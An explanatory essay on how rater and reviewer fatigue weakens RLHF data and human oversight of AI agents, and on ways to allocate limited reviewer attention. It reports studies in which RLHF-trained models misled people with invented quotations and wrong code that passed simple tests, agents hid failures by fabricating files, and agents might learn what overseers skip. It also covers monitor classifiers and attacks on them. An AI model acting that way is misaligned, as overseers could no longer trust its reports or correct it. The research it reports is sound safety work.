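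The last stage of training can enlarge a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of ratings come from people whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one style of answer. This raises overall preference for that style from 50% to 53% and its score by 0.12. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of that style by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. The odds rise by about 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

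Hiring more raters helps less if they share the same working conditions. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within a group. Their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss of precision could be much smaller or larger.

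### What is known about tired raters

Few studies directly measure fatigue in preference rating. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF datasets usually leave out raters' time on task, breaks and workload, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content. They hypothesise that distressed raters come to favour emotionally validating answers, but this is untested. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to raters' mood and fatigue, but its experiments used simulated raters programmed to tire after a set number of labels.

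The closest evidence comes from people who label text. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students judge the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two of them also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which could mean they had stopped judging each tweet separately.

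Tiredness is only one possible reason. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines, and the students spread the work over more days. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time interpret borderline cases similarly. The students could not see each other's labels, but they might also have been sitting together and talking. Harder tweets seem a less likely cause, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length, although length is a crude measure of difficulty.

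Speed did not explain the decline either. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest fall came between the first two batches, while agreement was still high. Some of the speedup probably came from practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) describes a similar drop in labelling time over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, which is early for fatigue to set in.

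A rater's standards can also shift from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, two people labelled items that included 80 hidden repeats. One rater gave the same label both times in 61 cases and the other in 67. One of the two labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a check for drift within a session would have missed the change.

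The order of items may also affect ratings. A rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. That is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Showing items in random order spreads these effects more evenly across the data, but it doesn't make any single rating more reliable. Screen layout can change ratings too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, and 33.8% when the same questions were arranged differently.

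### Less time for each answer

Commercial raters have described much tighter time limits than most researchers set. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that people rating Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. A later Guardian report, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater of Google's Gemini models whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If a task contained two responses, reading them once at an ordinary speed would take about four minutes, so the time left for checking facts would have fallen from 26 minutes to 11.

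Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer, however much time they have. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google's contractor told raters to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that ratings also cover style and format, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. These accounts are good evidence of time pressure, but they don't show that hurried ratings made Gemini worse.

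There is even less evidence on pay per item. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages and time pressure among the problems of data workers in the United States, but such a list cannot show how a different rate of pay would change their ratings. Pay per item does give raters an incentive to hurry. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater who takes five minutes on each earns $6 an hour, while one who takes a minute earns $30.

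A flat fee also rewards finishing early. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students produced a total of 10,800 labels. Each worked for about six hours, averaging one label every six seconds, and received a $75 gift card, or about 2 cents per label. Six seconds may have been enough if they only had to compare a short answer with a known correct one, but it would be far too little for comparing two 500-word answers.

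### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In the best-known study of raters with limited time, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

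| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. Laziness doesn't explain the change, because people used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test that the students wrote.

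The raters had little time for the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But nobody judged the same answers without a time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the errors came from hurrying.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which did not contain the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. That model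 could hardly learn to be correct, so persuasion was its main way to score well.

The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. They did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the training with the other reward model. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate.

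The original human results still show that well-written but wrong answers can fool people who have little time, but the results are poor evidence of how often normal training produces such answers. Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They consider paid annotators a different case.

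### What quality controls miss

Companies and researchers use several controls to find careless raters. One is to mix in items with known answers. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges of long videos, made 10% of its items trivial questions and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed one. This catches people who click at random, since someone guessing between two options has only a 3% chance of getting five such items right. It would miss a rater who reads just enough to answer an easy question.

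*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens to a hundred known-answer items that look like the real ones, because raters can learn to recognise a small set. It also requires the answers to be certain, which is a problem for preference rating because the comparisons with a certain answer tend to be the easy ones. The choice of items matters as much as their number, because if the better answer in every known pair is also the longer one, a rater who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score. Including pairs where the better answer is short and the worse one is long would expose this shortcut.

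Agreement between raters is an even weaker way to detect shortcuts. Imagine three careful raters who each make the right choice 80% of the time and err independently. All three agree on only 52% of pairs, but their majority is right on 90%. Three other raters always choose the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. They agree every time but are right on only 60%, so ranking the two teams by agreement would favor the less accurate one.

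Removing the raters who disagree can make this worse. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about time, collected five ratings per task and dropped the rater with the lowest estimated competence until agreement passed a set level. This may well have removed careless raters. But competence estimates usually depend on how well a rater matches the others, so if four of the five used the same shortcut, the careful fifth would probably be dropped first.

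An average can also hide a decline. The Setswana labels had an overall agreement of 76, which is "excellent" by a common convention, but the last batch scored 60. Reporting each batch separately would have shown the decline while the students were still working.

The same study of time judgements required workers to spend at least five seconds on each task and to have had more than 95% of their past work approved. The first rule stops only the fastest clicking, and the second depends on how carefully earlier clients checked. Spending longer on a task doesn't guarantee careful work either. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases, workers recruited later took longer but passed fewer quality checks. Hidden repeat tasks identify raters who contradict themselves, but they miss raters who always choose the longer answer, because those raters are consistent.

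Some ratings don't reflect any preference, so quality controls have none to check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people asked to rate a greeting or a routine fact will give a number because the task requires one. Forcing a choice also hides uncertainty. Letting raters answer "I can't tell" would at least record which comparisons need more time or a different expert.

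### When approvals become training data

Users who approve an agent's work could also shape later models. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that begins when tired or distracted users approve plans because the writing is smooth. If the developer treats those approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give users even less reason to stop and check. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer wants carefully checked work but measures only approval.

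The first link has good support. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, although it is less clear how much fatigue contributed. There is also evidence that training on human preferences can reward the wrong qualities. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer chatbot answers that match a user's views. Wen's experiment and the research on ChatGPT's style both suggest that people check fluent answers less well.

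The evidence linking those findings is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers often evaluate agents by completed tasks and user disapproval, but it is unclear how many companies also train agents on approval clicks. Nobody appears to have shown that an agent became easier to approve because its users were tired, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They also suggest that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files, but an agent can hide a failure without having learned what its overseer is likely to inspect.

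An experiment could test the conjecture that training on tired reviewers' approvals makes an agent's errors harder to catch. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from the first ten requests of each session and another on approvals from after the fiftieth, using the same mix of tasks. Fresh reviewers would then check both agents' work. If they missed more errors in the second agent's work, and the errors were otherwise equally difficult, the result would directly support the conjecture.

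### Replacing the raters

One reply is that developers need human raters less and less, because AI models can compare answers and automatic tests can check code or mathematics, all without getting tired. In some tasks, AI labels also compare well with human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. This is a good argument for replacing hurried crowd work with AI labels on similar tasks.

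An automatic test can remove the need for a rater if it is thorough, but one that covers too little repeats the rater's shortcut on every example. The researchers trained Wen's programming model using two simple tests per problem, chosen to imitate how people check code. It learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. When the researchers instead rewarded real correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

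AI judges have consistent biases of their own, which more data doesn't correct. The judges in *PlaylistEval* favoured an answer because of its position, though neither position was better. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people and several AI judges decided which facts about a user were relevant to a request. The people marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the AI judges marked 40 to 60%. A chatbot trained on the AI judgements could learn to mention a user's hobbies when the user had only asked about a train.

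Noticing that difference took human judgement, which is still the standard for much of what people want from an AI. Good human judgement is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains about 3,100 expert ratings and comparisons of AI outputs and values the experts' time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. Most developers could not afford millions of judgements at that price, but a few thousand might be enough to test an AI judge.

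If those few thousand labels come from tired people, the test can be misleading. When Abdulmumin and colleagues tested GPT-5, it matched about 62% of their students' majority labels. Some of the mismatches are surely the model's mistakes. Others may come from tweets the students labelled late in the project, when they agreed with each other much less. The score doesn't distinguish between the two.

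## How to use limited reviewer attention

When reviewers miss errors, sending them more items to check helps only while they can examine the extra items properly. Beyond that point, harmless items use up attention that reviewers will need later for a dangerous one.

### When more review lowers safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this problem with a guard, a program that gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest, which means sending them to a person. The person's reliability, r, is the chance that they catch a dangerous action:

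r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in their first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions after 65 reviews.

Turan tried this on 125 agent actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The table shows the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

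| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through, while escalating everything lets about 47 through. At the lower rate, the guard allows some dangerous actions without review, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the actions that are escalated.

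Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so one more review at the end of the day can only help. The harm comes from safe actions that tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would never be worse than escalating only some actions. That is possible when checking a day's finished reports, but not when approving a live agent's commands, which have to be answered as they arrive.

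Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from real people. A curve this steep makes it unsurprising that too much escalation does harm. If reviewers stayed equally reliable however many actions they reviewed, escalating everything would be safest. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

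The labels are also uncertain, because they are one author's judgements. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their majority matched the author's label for 74% of actions. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, while nearly all real permission prompts are probably harmless, so the 64% doesn't show how much a company should escalate. A company could find its own limit by planting errors at different points in a session and seeing when reviewers start to catch fewer of them.

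### Sharing work with a tiring expert

Turan's guard applies the same threshold all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that instead changes which items go to the person as the session continues. FALCON is a form of learning to defer, in which a program learns to decide whether the AI or a person should handle each item. Most earlier learning-to-defer methods assume that the person is equally accurate throughout the session.

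FALCON's simulated expert first improves with practice and then tires. If ρ is the number of items the expert has handled, their accuracy, w, follows one formula during the warm-up and another during the decline:

warm-up: w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ ÷ ρ_peak)²

decline: w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) ÷ (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w_peak after ρ_peak items and then falls towards w_base. The decline is half complete at ρ_mid, and k sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches about 100% after 5 images. It then falls to 85% after 38 images and 73% after 60.

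The program bases each decision on the current image and on ρ, which together make up the "state". Giving an image to the expert adds one to ρ, which affects the expert's accuracy on every later image, while giving it to the AI leaves ρ unchanged. The program learns to get as many images right as it can over the whole session, so it may give an easy image to the AI to save the expert's attention for a hard one.

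The program also has a budget, such as a requirement that the expert handle between 55% and 65% of images. If the program goes outside those limits during training, a penalty grows until it comes back within them. The expert doesn't recover from fatigue during a session but starts the next one fresh.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. Each score below is the accuracy averaged over every split of the work between the AI and the simulated expert.

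| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs that evoke emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON does better each time, by 1 to 3 points. In further tests on the everyday objects, with fatigue patterns it had not trained on specifically, it led by 4.2 points when the expert tired quickly and 4.6 when they tired at a normal rate. It still led by 2.5 points when the expert stayed highly accurate, so part of its advantage seems to come from something other than allowing for fatigue.

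Zhang and colleagues tested no new people for the paper's "Real-world Human Studies" section. They took a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to simulated experts classifying the images of colon tissue. FALCON again beat the other methods. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many radiologists produced the curve, and they acknowledge that the evaluation relies on simulated performance.

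The curve comes from Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), which analysed a national self-assessment scheme and found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. According to Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, that result fits the idea that readers need more evidence before reporting cancer as they go on. FALCON's simulated experts instead make random mistakes when they tire. The difference matters because a reviewer who has only become more cautious about reporting errors might improve after a reminder, without handing any work to the AI.

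### Breaks and rotation

Rest restored detection in Mackworth's clock test, but the evidence from professionals at work is less encouraging. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that experts reading mammograms in England recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session. By the 200th woman since their last break of at least 20 minutes, the rate had fallen to 3.24%, but they caught about the same share of cancers. A break seems to have made experts more willing to suspect cancer without helping them find more of it. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, that difference in recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls.

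An earlier study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven readers. After a break of more than an hour, the readers' recall rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the first ten cases than in the next ten.

Experts in the English study chose their own breaks, so those who felt tired may have stopped before their work got worse. The study also does not rule out a moderate decline in detection. For every five additional mammograms, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If the trend was constant, the lower limit would mean a 21% fall in the odds over 200 mammograms.

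Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which the rate of cancers found did fall, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. In an airport study they cite, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and took breaks when they wanted caught as many projected threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

If two people check every item, an organisation could try to keep them from being tired on the same items. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, pointed out that the two people reading a batch of mammograms in England usually went through it in the same order, so any decline in performance would affect the same women twice. They proposed that one reader start from the end.

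Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. In a randomised trial of more than a million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference that was not significant. The batches contained only 30 to 50 women and took perhaps 15 to 25 minutes to read, so the readers may not have tired enough for the order to matter.

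Rotation has even less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, but they give no effect sizes, and nobody appears to have tested this with reviewers of AI systems. Working without AI could at least help people keep their skills. But frequent changes could slow reviewers down and lead to more false alarms. The English experts took an average of 74 seconds over the first woman's mammograms in a session and 61 seconds over the 100th, and they raised the most false alarms at the start. Someone who changed tasks every 20 minutes might never get past that early stage.

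These results support letting experienced reviewers choose when to take breaks more than they support requiring a break every 20 minutes. They may not apply to a developer answering permission prompts, who would rather be doing something else and hasn't been trained to spot dangerous commands.

### Answering before the AI does

Even a rested reviewer can follow a wrong suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements.

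One group answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Another group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and when the AI was unsure, one of those groups also saw how confident it was. The last group had no AI.

The three designs that encouraged thinking significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. This comparison combines all three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of answering first. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own.

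People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses review software by user satisfaction could end up with the least protective version.

Answering first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to judge a case alone and two minutes to check a suggested answer. Checking 100 suggestions takes a little over three hours, and judging all 100 cases first adds more than eight. An organisation with limited time could ask for a first answer only when a mistake would be serious, or on a random sample of cases. Users of AI agents often have no answer of their own to record, because they gave the agent the task to avoid working it out.

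### Second readers

Adding a second reviewer takes a lot of time, but large studies have measured how much the second reviewer adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who did not know each other's decision. The table's numbers of women without cancer were calculated by subtraction.

| | First reader | Added by second reader |
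|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. Each additional cancer came with about 6.5 unnecessary recalls, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. The second reader also had to check about 1,200 women to find one more cancer, which would take about 23 hours at the English experts' average of 69 seconds per woman. That may well be worthwhile for a cancer, but few companies would spend that long to find one more wrong date in an internal report.

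A second reviewer of AI output could add more than this, because many first reviewers of AI work miss a much larger share of errors than these mammogram readers probably did. The second reviewer would add less if both people read the same persuasive explanation from the AI and overlooked the same flaw. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second review for consequential actions, which is a sensible way to limit the extra work.

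### One plan instead of many prompts

An organisation can also ask reviewers to make fewer decisions. Suppose a coding agent needs 30 commands to update a website. It could interrupt its user 30 times, present one plan in advance, or show all its changes together at the end. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the last option, because people can then judge related actions together.

In Turan's model, 30 separate prompts would exceed the limit of a reviewer with a capacity of 25, while a plan covering the same 30 steps would count as one review. This underestimates the work of reviewing a plan, because a person who reads it properly still has to think about every step. If they approve it without doing so, a single careless approval lets all 30 steps through.

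Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual prompts. This is the only direct evidence on plans, and it doesn't show that users catch more of the dangerous steps when they review a plan. A fair test would put the same dangerous command in a plan for half of the participants and in a separate prompt for the rest, then compare how many in each group noticed it. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance faced fewer prompts but blocked less of what the agent should not have done, which gives some reason for caution.

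Reviewing plans also catches different problems than reviewing finished batches. A user can reject a plan before anything happens, but the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention. A finished batch shows what the agent changed, but seeing this is too late if the agent has deleted a database. Reviewing finished batches therefore makes sense when the changes are easy to undo, and requiring approval beforehand makes sense when they aren't.

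### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

In August 2026, Anthropic changed its default so that people no longer handle most routine approvals. The change followed an experiment in which its classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and testers blocked 13.6%. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service.

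Such a filter could make human attention more useful. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. If the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the safe ones (the false-alarm rate Anthropic reported for an earlier version), it will block about 13 commands, 9 of them dangerous. About 69% of the blocked commands would deserve rejection, compared with 1% of the original 1,000. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a reviewer would probably do better on the 13 than on the 1,000. But about one dangerous command would still run without human review.

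Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier does not eliminate risk. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks like these are less common.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally may be hard to follow, because once the prompts are gone, an agent may make such a change without interrupting the user first. A company could list actions that always need a person's approval, such as changing a payment system, even when the classifier labels them safe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits so that agents interrupt people only when a decision needs human judgement.

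People who no longer approve individual steps may lose track of what the agent is doing, and then struggle when it needs their help. This is a reasonable objection to classifier approval, but people who approve almost every prompt may not be keeping track either. Summaries of the agent's work at sensible points might inform them better than approval prompts do.

Removing the prompts can also create more work for other reviewers. Anthropic reports that users in organisations that adopted the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests. Productive teams may have been more likely to adopt it, so the classifier may not have caused all of the increase. But if pull requests rise by 25% and the hours for code review stay the same, the time available for each one falls by 20%.

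### Which items deserve deep review

If people cannot check everything carefully, someone has to decide what they should check. The four co-design workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show how unnatural this can feel. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with marking experience had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds for each.

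Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later concluded that they did not have enough time for this, and participants described it as inefficient and frustrating. One group of psychologists blamed the layout, saying it looked like an ordinary pile of exams and made them fall back into old habits.

Participants then suggested checking only some of the answers. They thought the AI was more likely to misgrade unusual answers and those given no marks or full marks. Some wanted to check students the AI had narrowly failed, and one wanted to start with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Some also suggested checking whatever was easiest or most enjoyable, but that is no reason to expect more errors in those answers.

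The groups designed screens to support these choices. All four designs let reviewers sort or group the answers, and two left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged people to go through every answer. The workshops did not measure how many mistakes participants caught, so they offer ideas for choosing items but no evidence that any of them works.

To rank items, a reviewer can take the expected benefit of a check from the earlier rule and divide it by the time the check takes:

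harm prevented per minute = chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm if missed ÷ minutes per check

Suppose that a proper check of each student's answer takes two minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and that wrongly failing a student is ten times as bad as any other grading error. The chances of error in the table are invented.

| Kind of answer | Number | Chance the grade is wrong | Harm if missed | Harm prevented per minute |
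|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the pass mark | 10 | 10% | 10 | 0.40 |
| AI has low confidence, result not in doubt | 12 | 30% | 1 | 0.12 |
| All others | 60 | 3% | 1 | 0.012 |

In 20 minutes, the reviewer can check all ten answers just below the pass mark. The low-confidence grades are three times as likely to be wrong, but errors in them do much less harm. If wrongly failing a student were only twice as bad as another error, it would be better to check the low-confidence grades first.

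The choice of which answers to review also affects what kind of mistakes people correct. One participant looked mainly at answers with full marks, where they could only take marks away, and felt bad about lowering students' grades. Another aimed to save students from failing unfairly and enjoyed the task more. An organisation that checks only the highest or only the lowest marks will correct errors in only one direction.

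### A quick look at everything or a close look at some

Reviewers can also spread their time thinly over every item. Suppose an AI system writes 600 reports a month, 30 of which contain an error, and the reviewer has 20 hours. The reviewer can spend 2 minutes on every report or 12 minutes on 100 of them. Assume that a 2-minute review catches 30% of errors and a 12-minute review catches 90%, and that a risk score can identify 100 reports that contain 18 of the errors, 16 of them in the riskiest 80.

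| How the reviewer spends 20 hours | Errors in the reports they read | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on all 600 | 30 | 9 |
| 12 minutes on 100 chosen at random | 5 | 4.5 |
| 12 minutes on the 100 riskiest | 18 | 16.2 |
| 12 minutes on the 80 riskiest and 20 others at random | 16.5 | 14.9 |

In the same amount of time, closely reading a random sample catches half as many errors as glancing at everything, because a close look takes six times as long but is only three times as likely to catch an error. The random sample would catch more only if the quick look caught fewer than 15% of errors. Reviews can be that poor, as the testers' 13.6% shows, but the testers were reviewing permission prompts, which are very different from reports.

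Closely reading the 100 reports with the highest risk scores can catch more errors than quickly looking at every report, but only if those 100 contain more than 10 of the 30 errors. A random sample of 100 would contain about 5.

Reviewers can also use a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong. Someone who glances at all 600 reports and finds 9 errors might conclude that 1.5% are faulty, when the true figure is 5%. Someone who reads 100 random reports closely would typically find four or five errors. That would give a much better estimate, although with so few errors the true rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

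A close review can also reveal faults that a quick one would almost never catch. Suppose 12 of the 600 reports use an outdated exchange rate. In each of those 12, a reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing the error in 2 minutes and an 80% chance in 12 minutes. Glancing at every report gives an 11% chance of finding the problem, while reading 100 random reports closely gives about an 82% chance. Once the reviewer has found one case, someone can search the other reports for the same rate.

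This is a good reason to keep some random reviews even when a risk score works well. In the table, replacing 20 of the riskiest reports with random ones means reviewers catch about one fewer error a month. But the organisation then regularly checks reports with low risk scores, and without those checks it would never learn that the score was wrong about them. Collecting 100 of these random reviews would take about five months, so the check would be slow to reveal a new problem.

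Even the best plan in the table lets about 14 faulty reports through each month. That may be acceptable if the errors are easy to correct later. If one of them could kill a patient, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer AI-written reports, because choosing more carefully which reports to review is not enough.
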